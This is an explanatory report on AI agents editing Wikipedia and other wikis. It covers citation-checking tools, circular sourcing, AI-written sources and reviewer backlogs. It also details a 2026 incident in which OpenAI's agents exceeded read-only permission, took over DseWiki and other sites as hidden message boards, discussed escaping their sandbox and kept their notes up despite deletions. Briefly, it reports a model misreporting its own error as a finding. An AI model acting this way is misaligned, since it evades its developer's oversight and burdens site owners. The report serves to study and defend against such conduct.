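Reviewers could save time by asking writers to quote the source passage that supports each claim. When Pangram flags a participant's text, Wiki Education now removes it from the article and asks the participant for these quotes. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the share of student work flagged has fallen to just above 10% since the organization began intervening, although it has no good way to tell how much AI text Pangram misses.

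A program can instantly check whether a quotation appears in the source, so a person only has to judge whether it supports the sentence. If that judgment takes one minute, checking the 100 articles takes 50 hours instead of 250. This check also helps honest writers. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a project that tied each of its numerical claims to an exact quotation. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed, four because they went further than the evidence, although the author had read the papers and was under no deadline.

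A quotation can be genuine and still not support the claim it is cited for. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models back up medical claims with exact quotations. Where the quotations were real, another language model, applying a strict test, judged that they supported 79% of GPT-5 mini's claims but only 36% of GPT-4.1 mini's.

### Software that checks citations

Volunteers have built tools that compare claims with their sources. When an editor clicks on a reference, a script by Alaexis (*AI Source Verification*) has a language model judge whether the source supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. A 2026 proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator, *Consider the reference popup as an entry point*, would let readers request the same check.

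Alaexis tested several models on a small set of Wikipedia citations and posted the results under Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*. The best was Anthropic's Claude, with a "specificity" of about 70% and fewer than 15% false positives. Those figures are inconsistent under the usual definitions, since a specificity of 70% means 30% false positives. They probably mean that Claude caught about 70% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged fewer than 15% of the supported ones. If so, in a set of 1,000 claims with 100 unsupported, it would catch about 70 of those and wrongly flag up to 135 others. That is accurate enough to show editors which citations to check, but not to delete text automatically.

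A bigger or more expensive model might not be much better at checking claims against sources. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and sources and found no statistically clear difference in how well they judged factual support. But the "correct" answers came from a panel of six language models, so the test couldn't reveal mistakes they all share.

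Having the source in front of the model matters more. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models whether 100 references were valid. Half of the references were valid. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, even though they had been told to search online. *CiteCheck* (2026) avoids relying on a model's memory by retrieving the publication's record first and asking the model only to compare the reference with that record.

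*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) ranks checks by difficulty. The easiest is whether the link works, and the next is whether the page is on the same subject as the claim. The students' articles would mostly have passed both, so these checks would have missed most of the problems Wiki Education found.

Often the software can't read the source. In the Wikimedia trial, it could fetch only about three-quarters of 251 recently cited web pages. Most of the others blocked the request, and the sample already excluded citations to printed books. An operator who knows this can cite pages that block automated visitors.

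The operator can also run the same tools before posting and correct whatever they flag. An agent can then get a false claim past a good checker only by citing a source that contains it.

### False claims that acquire real sources

Sometimes Wikipedia itself creates that source by accident. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up as a private joke. The name stayed in the article for six years. *Brazilian aardvark*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the episode, reports that it spread to several newspapers and to books from university presses. By 2014, the coati article cited one of those newspapers as evidence for the name.

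Once a reliable outlet repeats an error like this, the error satisfies the sourcing rule and is hard to remove. *Circular reporting* describes how someone added a wrong release year, 1991, to the article on a Casio watch in 2009, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. People who contacted primary sources were repeatedly told the year was 1989, but Wikipedia normally treats the BBC as reliable, so the wrong date stayed until another news outlet wrote about the mistake in 2019.

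The policy forbids sources that rely on Wikipedia, but a newspaper rarely admits that it copied a fact from there. The Signpost suggests checking whether the claim existed before Wikipedia carried it. Half of this is easy, because page histories show when each sentence first appeared. If every source for a claim is newer than the sentence, an editor has good reason to be suspicious.

Language models could make circular citation more common and harder to trace. They are trained on Wikipedia, so a model can repeat an error from an article, and someone can publish the error on a website without having opened the article.

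### Websites that spread propaganda

Other sources exist to spread a message. The Pravda network is a group of roughly 90 sites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages, at a rate of one article every few seconds. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to these sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Most were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in English. Editors could use the links to cite Russian state media material that they couldn't have cited directly. The count doesn't show who added the links, though, and some editors probably mistook the sites for ordinary news.

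Propaganda can also reach Wikipedia through sources that editors trust. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found that 919 sites outside the Pravda network had linked to the network's articles in a year. Of the 303 that published in English, 81% treated the article they linked to as credible, including pages at The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. An editor who cites one of those pages breaks no rule, and a ban on the Pravda sites wouldn't prevent the citation.

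### How much of the web AI has written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. This gives an idea of how many possible sources now contain machine-written text.

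The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran one detector on every page and a second on the English ones, then corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They used pages from before 2022, when very little AI text existed, to measure how often the detectors flag human writing, and collections of known AI text to measure how much AI writing the detectors miss. If current models' text is harder to detect than the text in those collections, the true share of AI text is higher than the estimate.

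AI editing doesn't make a page false, and many of these pages would never have counted as reliable. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% on the most connected. Visokay and colleagues cite a figure that is more worrying for Wikipedia. An audit of American newspapers in summer 2025 found signs of AI use in about 9% of articles, mostly at small local outlets. A local paper is often the only source for a Wikipedia article about a small town.

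### When agents write the source too

Checking an article's claims against its sources still works when large numbers of AI agents write the article, as long as they don't also write the sources, because an operator with a thousand accounts can't make The New York Times print a sentence. The main limit on checking is then the reviewers' time. If agents also write a source, a false claim can pass the check because the source supports it.

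Wiki-PR planted articles on content farms so that it could cite them. AI agents could go much further by building a local news site with five years of back issues and a page of invented staff, then a second site that quotes the first. Under the policy, surprising claims need several high-quality sources, but several sources are better evidence than one only if they are independent, and the same is true of editors.

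Editors would still have some advantages. They can trust a publisher because other people have relied on it for years, and a long record of use is much harder to fake than a website. Once they recognize a fake site, they can search for every article that links to it, and one entry on the blacklist stops all the operator's agents from linking to it again. But the operator can register another domain for a few dollars, while editors have to notice and discuss each one.

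Editors can also catch a false claim whose source looks fine if the claim contradicts another article. The Signpost describes CLAIRE, an AI tool that looks for contradictions between articles. Experienced editors who used it found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time. An operator could edit the other article to match, but someone might notice that second edit.

For disputed claims, editors could require sources from publishers with an established record, or sources that predate the dispute. This would keep out most manufactured sources, but also honest new publications and much of the press in smaller languages, and a rule about dates can't work for breaking news. This would protect best the subjects that major newspapers and scholars cover. For a village, a minor company or a forgotten battle, the only source may be a website unfamiliar to editors, who would have to choose between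 trusting it and leaving the subject out.

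## What happened when AI agents coordinated on a small wiki

In the spring of 2026, AI agents flooded a wiki with thousands of pages. The flood tested several defenses that small wikis share with Wikipedia, although the agents weren't trying to get false claims accepted.

The site was DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers. Anyone could edit it, as on Wikipedia, but it had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, hosts it from Graz in Austria, though most reports call it a German website.

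### Answers for the next agent

OpenAI had set the agents to look up figures on the web, such as wages in US census data. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the time limits shrank from round to round until some agents had only 13 seconds to answer. Later groups of agents got the same questions as earlier ones, so an agent that had found an answer could save the others a search by leaving it in a note where they would see it. The agents found ways to post on the web, although the researchers who discovered the notes think OpenAI had allowed the agents only to read it, as Satter and Seetharaman report for Reuters in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*.

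It is unclear how so many agents ended up on the same obscure site. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) suggests that training may have taught later agents where to look. If so, copies of a model can meet in the same place without anyone arranging it, just as they can reach the same opinion without communicating.

Willison's timeline begins on May 11, when agents made test edits on another wiki. On May 24 they started posting lists of links on DseWiki, and on June 2 a moderator noticed and began cleaning up. Edits jumped on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 over the following week. On June 21, someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the wiki the way a person would. The edits stopped the next day, except for a last burst on July 1 and 2 about a different subject.

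Reports give several totals, mainly because they count different things.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 13,403 edits | DseWiki, in the data that the researchers published |
| 14,666 edits | All the wikis in those data |
| More than 15,000 edits | DseWiki, according to Reuters |
| About 17,000 edits | DseWiki, according to the researchers |
| About 18,000 posts | All the sites in the researchers' report |

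### How the wiki's defenses held up

Open editing let the agents post under more than 3,700 made-up names. The English Wikipedia limits each network address to six new temporary accounts a day, so creating that many from one address would take more than 600 days. That limit might not have hindered the agents much, though, because they could have exchanged the same notes under a few names.

The page history made some of the damage easy to repair. Agents replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and someone restored it each time. But most of the damage was new pages, about 4,600, compared with the 2,640 that people had written since 2001. A new page has no earlier version to restore, so the moderator had to delete each one.

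The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening for weeks. Cornelißen reports that at the peak, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while agents created about 400, so the backlog grew by about 300 a day. The agents also adapted to the deletions and kept their notes available.

Even a faster moderator might not have stopped the exchange, because agents use a note with the answer to a 30-second question within minutes. Deleting the note that evening is too late to prevent this, whereas deleting a false sentence from an encyclopedia article still protects everyone who reads the article afterwards.

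Network addresses gave a strong clue to who ran the agents but did not identify the operator. About 98.5% of the agents' edits on DseWiki came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many other customers use. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*), but anyone can choose a name like that. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* adds that the researchers also found related traffic from the service that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages. The visit from OpenAI's own network the day before the edits stopped was better evidence, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

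The addresses could have been more useful for stopping the agents than for identifying them. A wiki with two edits a year could have blocked all of Azure from editing, probably without losing a contributor. That would have stopped all but about 250 of the 17,000 edits, though the agents might well have found another route. The same block would work less well against edits sent through home internet connections, like those of the agent HermeneuticMind on Wikipedia.

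The operator seems to have stopped the agents. The moderator had been deleting pages for almost three weeks when OpenAI's staff apparently saw the wiki, and the flood ended a day later. If the agents had been an approved bot on Wikipedia, their user page would have named someone to contact on June 2.

On September 4, the day the story became public, Leitner put a notice on the front page saying that editing now required a password, which people could get by asking. The wiki had been open to anyone for 25 years.

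### A search through public records

In July 2026, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, then went looking for agents elsewhere on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a language model from another company, what kinds of websites agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis. On DseWiki, they used the edit history to rebuild the pages that the moderator had deleted. The moderator had noticed the spam on June 2 but had no way of knowing that it was part of something larger. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* therefore can't be quite right that nobody had noticed the activity until late August.

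Outsiders would find it much harder to repeat this investigation on the English Wikipedia, which hides deleted pages and network addresses from the public. Such an investigation would depend on Wikipedia's own volunteers and staff.

The researchers had only the agents' posts to each other, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They could not see the reasoning behind the posts, and they had to guess at some of what the agents did.

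Once the data was public, other people quickly found more sites. Within hours, a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Others searched for the obscure questions the agents had been trying to answer, such as one about cancer rates in Iowa.

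By September 9, investigators' counts of further sites ranged from "more than 10", the number they all accepted, to 23. The researchers' own list has 30 sites, including DseWiki. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Agenten*, sorts them into 16 wikis, nine link shorteners, and a remainder that is mostly sites for storing text. Agents had also published about 80 nearly empty packages in a public library of software for the programming language Ruby.

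Many of the finds were small. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a chemistry wiki a Massachusetts teacher had set up for a high school class received close to 30 edits between May and July. That is about ten a month, which the owner of a neglected site could miss. Axios warns that much of this is unconfirmed and that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. The true total could be lower, because some of the finds may be mistaken, or higher, because other traces may still be undiscovered.

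### OpenAI's response

Reuters reported on September 4 that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet, and that some of the company's investigators had wanted to look further but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." According to medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026), the company also said that it had been transparent and had worked with outside parties in good faith, but could not comment in detail because it had not been able to examine the research. Willison calls the denial "quite narrow", and it does not rule out resistance from people outside the legal team.

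The next day, OpenAI posted a longer statement, reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI called the "wiki incident" a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had acted against their developer's intentions, and said it was similar to cases the company had already published. It also said that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting such behavior, and promised one. On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior.

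OpenAI had published earlier examples of agents misusing the internet, but they were too general to help a moderator with hundreds of new pages to delete. OpenAI also didn't say in its statement when it had learned of the activity. If its staff made the June 21 visit, the company took more than ten weeks to publicly acknowledge the case. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. Leitner said the company had not contacted him as of September 9.

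Leitner did not blame the agents. He told Reuters that responsibility lay "with the people and organizations behind" them.

### What Wikimedia found on its own sites

The reports prompted the Wikimedia Foundation to search its own sites for agents, mainly OpenAI's. It published the results on October 5, and Greig (2026) summarizes them in *Wikimedia Foundation*. The foundation is careful to say that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents.

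Agents had edited Wikimedia's wikis without approval. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation as saying that none of these edits were on pages that general readers see and that "almost all of them were testing". InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that most were in sandboxes, which are pages set aside for practice. Such tests are a mild offense, and the English Wikipedia's bot policy doesn't require approval for them. A few edits were potentially malicious, because they seemed designed to misuse a citation tool.

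Some agents also tried and failed to misuse Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts for its volunteers. Others used it to write notes about their tasks. An exchange like the one on DseWiki could begin this way, but the foundation found no sign that the notes had led to coordination, and no evidence that agents had compromised its systems or data.

The heaviest burden was traffic. Agents made millions of automated requests, mostly to Wikidata and Wikimedia's image library, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's public query service. The foundation said this "may have contributed" to a partial outage of that service in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), citing Wikimedia's incident report, says that half of the outside queries timed out and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old. Wikipedia's editing rules would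 not have prevented this, because agents that only read data make no edits for anyone to revert.

The foundation complained about how much work the investigation took. It asked AI companies to at least make their agents easy for site owners to identify, so the owners can decide how to deal with them.

### Did Wikipedia's defenses make the difference?

Wikipedia, with its thousands of volunteers, probably would have coped with the flood of edits that hit DseWiki, which had one moderator. An extra 13,000 edits in a week would add only about 1% to the English edition's total. An edit filter could also block many of the long lists of links, because they look nothing like encyclopedia articles.

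The agents don't seem to have tried to turn Wikipedia into a message board, so its defenses against that were hardly tested. They may have chosen DseWiki because its software suited them, or because other agents' notes were already there. Once they had a working message board, they had little reason to build another on a site where someone might object.

The foundation's search could also have missed some agent activity. It concentrated on OpenAI, so it provides little evidence about agents from other companies. Wikipedia keeps records of the IP addresses behind edits for 90 days, so when the DseWiki story appeared on September 4, those records went back only to June 6. The foundation evidently had other records, since it connected the agents with traffic in May, but it may not have been able to recognize an agent that edited through an ordinary account that spring.

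An even bigger limitation is that neither case involved an attempt to change what an encyclopedia says. The agents on DseWiki gave their pages descriptive titles and repeated the same phrases so that other agents could find them, and the researchers could search for both. They had no reason to make an edit look like a person's work, and many used OpenAI's name. Agents instructed to make a company's article more flattering would avoid such searchable patterns, make their edits look like a person's work, and not use an AI company's name. The DseWiki case therefore provides a lot of evidence about volume and almost none about source checking or consensus.

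DseWiki may be a better guide to Wikipedia's smaller language editions than to the English one. Many of the 342 editions have only a few active volunteers, although editors from other wikis help to watch them. If agents created 400 pages a day on one of these editions, its administrators would soon be in the same position as DseWiki's moderator, and readers might take the pages for encyclopedia articles.

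## Who reviews the edits: volunteers and AI reviewers

DseWiki's moderator fell behind because agents created pages about four times as fast as one person could delete them. The English Wikipedia has thousands of people who check each other's work, but far fewer than it had at its peak. AI systems could take over some of the checking, and one encyclopedia already uses them for all of it.

### Fewer people in the discussions

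Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2001 to July 2025. They left out edits by people who weren't logged in and by bots they could identify, then sorted the rest by type of page. Governance pages hold policies and requests for comment, and each has a talk page where editors discuss it. The table shows how far monthly activity has fallen since its peak. Edits peaked around 2007.

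| Kind of page | Fall in edits | Fall in number of editors |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 55% | 69% |
| Talk pages of articles | 45% | 75% |
| Editors' own talk pages | 77% | 73% |
| Governance pages | 68% | 70% |
| Talk pages of governance pages | 78% | 78% |

Discussion of governance shrank the most. At its height, about 7% of active editors took part in a month, but only 0.8% did in June 2025. If that share still holds for the 286,000 accounts that edit in a month, about 2,300 people take part. Not all of them take part in important decisions, and the ban on AI-written articles drew fewer than 50 votes.

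Some of this decline may be harmless, since editors have less to argue about once the main rules are settled. Article talk pages are a better measure of each person's workload. Edits there fell by 45% and the number of editors by 75%, so the average participant now makes about twice as many edits as at the peak. The busiest 1% of editors also make a growing share of the edits on every kind of page except governance pages. Reeves and colleagues warn that a lot of work could stop if a few of these people left or burned out. But the number of newcomers who join discussions about articles has risen since early 2022.

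The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 doesn't seem to have changed these trends. Edits to governance pages immediately fell by 22% relative to edits to articles, and edits to their talk pages by 25%, but the researchers found no lasting change in direction. Their method compares discussions with articles, so it would miss anything that affected both equally. The data also end in July 2025, before the English Wikipedia had a guideline on AI-written articles and before TomWikiAssist. The data cover people who had chatbots to help them, but hardly any AI agents that edit on their own.

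### How a backlog grows

When more edits arrive each day than volunteers can review, the queue grows by the difference. If 400 edits arrive each day and volunteers review 100, 2,100 are waiting after a week. Even if no more edits arrive after that, volunteers need another three weeks to clear the queue.

If 400 edits arrive each day, doubling the number of reviewers so that they can check 200 a day still leaves 1,400 edits waiting after a week. The queue stops growing only when reviewers can check all 400 each day.

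Suppose the team can't grow and has to choose which edits to review. Of the 400 edits, 80 come from people who make a few each, and 320 come from agents run by four operators, each responsible for 80 edits. One edit in ten is bad. The table compares some rules the team could use to choose.

| Rule | Waiting after a week | Published without review in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Review every edit in order of arrival | 2,100 | 0 |
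| Review 100 random edits a day, publish the rest | 0 | 2,100 |
| Review the 100 on the most-read pages, publish the rest | 0 | 2,100, on quieter pages |
| Accept at most five edits a day from each operator | 0 | 0 |
| The same limit, with the agents spread over 64 unlinked accounts | 2,100 | 0 |

Random sampling catches only a quarter of the bad edits, or 10 of the 40 that arrive each day, but it works much better for judging an operator. If 20 of one operator's 80 edits are bad, a random sample of ten will include at least one bad edit about 95% of the time. The reviewer can then hold back all 80 until someone has looked at them.

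Reviewing the most-read pages first protects more readers with the same amount of work. If those pages get 90% of the views, the pages with unreviewed edits get only 10%. But an operator who knows the rule can edit only pages with few readers, where Zhemao's invented Russian history lasted for ten years. Language models are also trained on those pages.

The limit on each operator is the only rule in the table that leaves no edits waiting or unreviewed, but it does this by turning away 300 edits a day, most of them probably good. It works only if the team knows which accounts belong to which operator. If each of the four operators uses 16 accounts that nobody has linked, all 320 edits fit within the limit and the queue grows as before. Volunteers who find sockpuppets therefore also shorten the review queue.

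### Grokipedia, where an AI system decides

A language model can review an edit in seconds, so a site that relies on one could in principle avoid a backlog. The largest trial of this idea is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on October 27, 2025. Its articles come from xAI's language model, Grok. Readers can highlight a mistake and suggest a change, but they can't edit the text. According to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), a language model then decides whether to accept the suggestion and writes an explanation. Each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions.

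In the first few months, half of the suggestions got a decision within about three minutes. Grok soon became the main source of the suggestions it reviewed. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, which found that Grok was submitting more than three-quarters of them. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

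These rates show that Grok doesn't approve everything it proposes. For example, it proposed adding to the entry on the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the proposal as too minor. But a reviewer that rejects a third of proposals can still reject the wrong ones. On January 31, 2026, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although a batch released the day before had mentioned him several times.

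Researchers have mostly compared the sources that Grokipedia and Wikipedia cite. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), which covers nearly all of Grokipedia's articles at launch, found that Grokipedia had more citations than Wikipedia to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable". *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) classified almost 600,000 citations from 1,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects. A smaller share of Grokipedia's citations were to academic work and journalism, and a larger share were to think tanks, advocacy groups and material from ordinary internet users. The study did not measure accuracy, and it covered the subjects that Wikipedia's volunteers have revised most often. Grokipedia would probably have looked better on subjects they neglect.

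Grok then stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found no decisions dated after about April 24. Before that, Grok had accepted about three-quarters of the factual corrections. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they suggested adding an undisputed fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other users had already suggested it, and all the requests were stuck "in review". Archived copies of about 480 pages showed that their text had not changed since April either. xAI had not announced a halt, and by early August nobody outside the company seemed to know the reason.

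The queue held 13,002 suggestions. New ones had been arriving at only about 216 a week since the end of April, so most of the queue must have built up by then. At five minutes each, reviewing the new ones would take 18 hours a week, so one part-time employee could have kept up. But Grokipedia had nobody to take over from the model. When ClueBot NG stopped working in 2011, Wikipedia's volunteers were slower without it but eventually caught up.

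The halt was also hard to trace because the records had changed. In March, xAI's system apparently rewrote articles in bulk, and many suggestions no longer matched any text. Accepted suggestions then appeared in the log as rejected, even where the article still contained the change. This happened to nine of ten suggestions in the entry on the actress Prunella Scales. On Wikipedia, the page history would still show what had happened.

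Grokipedia also depended on a few volunteers. Thirteen people made nearly 40,000 suggestions, 42.6% of all those from humans. They could propose corrections but could not restart the reviews.

### Would a second model catch the first one's mistakes?

Grok judged corrections to articles it had written, which is risky for any model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites research showing that language models favor their own output. One possible reason is that a model produces and judges work by the same standards, so a model that rates cluttered charts highly will also draw them.

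A model can also mistake its own error for a finding. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer. This caused 22% of the runs to produce nothing, which GPT-6 Astra presented as a key finding about what those models could do. A reviewer that also assumed the empty runs reflected the models' abilities would have approved the report.

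The simplest remedy is to add a second reviewer. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad edits. If their misses are independent, both miss the same edit 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%. If they always miss the same edits, the second reviewer adds nothing and 10% still get through. Between these extremes, with p for each reviewer's chance of a miss and r for the correlation between their misses,

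chance that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had language models pick the better of two answers and compared the models' mistakes. To keep r realistic, the values in the table are based on two measurements from that paper.

| Pair of reviewers | r | Bad edits that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 |
| A leading model and a small open one | 0.07 | 16 |
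| Leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 60 |
| Identical | 1 | 100 |

The three leading models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and each was right more than 90% of the time. They made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues saw little difference between models from one company and models from several, so using a reviewer from another company may not help much.

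The small open models, which anyone can download, shared few of the leading models' mistakes but made many more of their own. They were right only about 66% of the time, so the second row of the table makes them look better than they are. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the group's effective number of independent opinions from 1.9 to 3.8. On one set of questions, however, a majority vote of the three leading models alone was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group. Checking an encyclopedia is a different task from choosing between two chatbot answers, so the exact correlations may not apply to it.

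A different kind of automated judge may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models built to give verdicts. Language models also made nearly all of one such model's confident mistakes, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other helped little.

In an experiment on real reviewing tasks, Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that a Claude model had produced. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so that model's skill may have mattered more than its independence. The study was small, and Song excluded some unreliable records.

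A second reviewer can also do damage if it is allowed to change the work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and another could rewrite them without running them. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, the share that worked rose from 72% to 90%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, the share fell from 91% to 83%, because GPT-5.5 fixed 3 solutions and broke 13. Claude fixed 3 and broke 3 when it reviewed its own. An AI reviewer on a wiki should therefore flag edits and leave the rewriting to someone else until tests show that it fixes more than it breaks.

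A check that doesn't rest on a model's opinion helps more reliably. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked recent models whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. In the main test, agents built software in 20 steps, each on top of the last. When agents were told only that their latest step had failed hidden tests and had one chance to repair it, the share of projects finished correctly rose from 51% to 59%. For an encyclopedia, the closest thing to a hidden test is the cited source, which citation-checking tools give the model to read.

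Sources can't settle many of an encyclopedia's decisions, such as whether a village festival deserves its own article or how much space a scandal should get in a biography. AI reviewers seem weaker than experienced people on questions of this kind. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models guessed which of two research proposals experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another expert.

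### Software that sorts, people who decide

AI systems can save volunteers a lot of work without making final decisions. ORES, for example, scores edits for patrollers. If the model makes a mistake, a bad edit waits longer for a reviewer, but no good edit is removed.

More recent measurements come from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Newer users there can only suggest edits, and it normally takes two votes from reviewers to accept or reject one. In *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3.9 million suggestions from 2011 to 2023, of which reviewers had rejected about 16%. They trained a model on 35 facts about each suggestion, such as the size of the change and how many of the user's earlier suggestions had been accepted.

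If people reviewed the 52.3% of suggestions that the model rated most suspicious, they would see 80.8% of those that deserved rejection. Reviewing only the top 14.6% would still show them 41.7%, nearly three times as many as a random sample of that size. A team that can review a quarter of its edits falls between these two points. In the earlier example, where 40 of 400 daily edits are bad, it would catch about 21 of the bad ones, compared with 10 if it chose edits at random.

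On a separate set of 500 suggestions, the trained model found 78% of the rejected ones, while three general language models without special training found between 24% and 31%. The best of the three was GPT-4o, and all of them are old by now. But the trained model also used data on how reviewers had treated each user in the past, which a newer language model wouldn't automatically have.

AI agents could weaken that advantage. The user's record was the strongest clue, and an agent can build a good one with small, harmless edits, the same way it can get past ClueBot NG. Also, of the 690 rejected suggestions the researchers read, only a quarter would have made the post wrong or worse, and about half made changes too trivial to be useful. So the model may be better at finding pointless formatting changes than false statements.

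Shanto and colleagues suggest that a site could automatically accept low-risk edits if nobody objects within a set time. That would shorten the queue, but the model's rating would no longer just help reviewers decide. A safe rating would be enough to get an edit accepted unless someone objected. An operator could then test edits until one got a low risk score, and wait for the site to accept it.

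Volunteers can guard against this by reviewing some edits that the model did not choose. Suppose the team spends 80 of its 100 daily reviews on the most suspicious edits and 20 on a random selection of the other 320. Based on the Stack Overflow figures, about 21 of those 320 would be bad, so reviewers should find about nine bad edits a week in the random selection. If they find 30, the model is probably missing a new kind of bad edit. The reviewers shouldn't see the model's scores for the random selection, because they might assume that an edit with a low score is fine. At five minutes an edit, the 20 random checks take less than two hours a day.

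## What carries over to an organization that runs many agents

Wikipedia's volunteers mostly deal with agents run by strangers. A company or laboratory whose own agents edit shared code, documents or data has an advantage because it already knows who runs them.

Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps has 1,000 agents maintaining its knowledge base, which employees use to repair pumps and advise customers. Twenty employees act as operators, each running 50 agents. Each agent makes 20 edits a day, for a total of 20,000. One Monday, an agent changes the maximum pressure listed for one pump from 6 bar to 16 bar.

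### Known agents, few reviewers

Finding out who runs a Wikipedia account can take months. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace unknown agents. A website plants distinctive text for an agent to pick up, and the AI vendor then searches its records for that text. The pump company doesn't need this for its own agents, because it created their accounts.

The organization can also log every instruction, search and edit, and keep the logs as long as it likes. Agents don't need the privacy that Wikipedia gives its volunteers. But the logs also record what employees told the agents to do, so the organization should limit who can read them.

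If something goes badly wrong, the company can stop all 1,000 agents at once by canceling their access, which DseWiki's moderator couldn't do. The company can't do this to other people's agents. When a failure spreads through a service that several organizations share, no operator can stop it alone, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

The company lacks Wikipedia's supply of independent reviewers. Its few human reviewers have the same employer and deadlines, and reviewing agents built on one model tend to make the same errors.

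It also lacks a sanction that is sure to deter an agent. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules, modeled partly on Wikipedia's, for knowledge bases run by agents. Johnson points out that many agents keep no memory between tasks, so an agent sanctioned today may have no record of the sanction tomorrow. Sanctions therefore have to be restrictions that the software enforces, and serious ones should include a notice to the operator, who can fix the agent.

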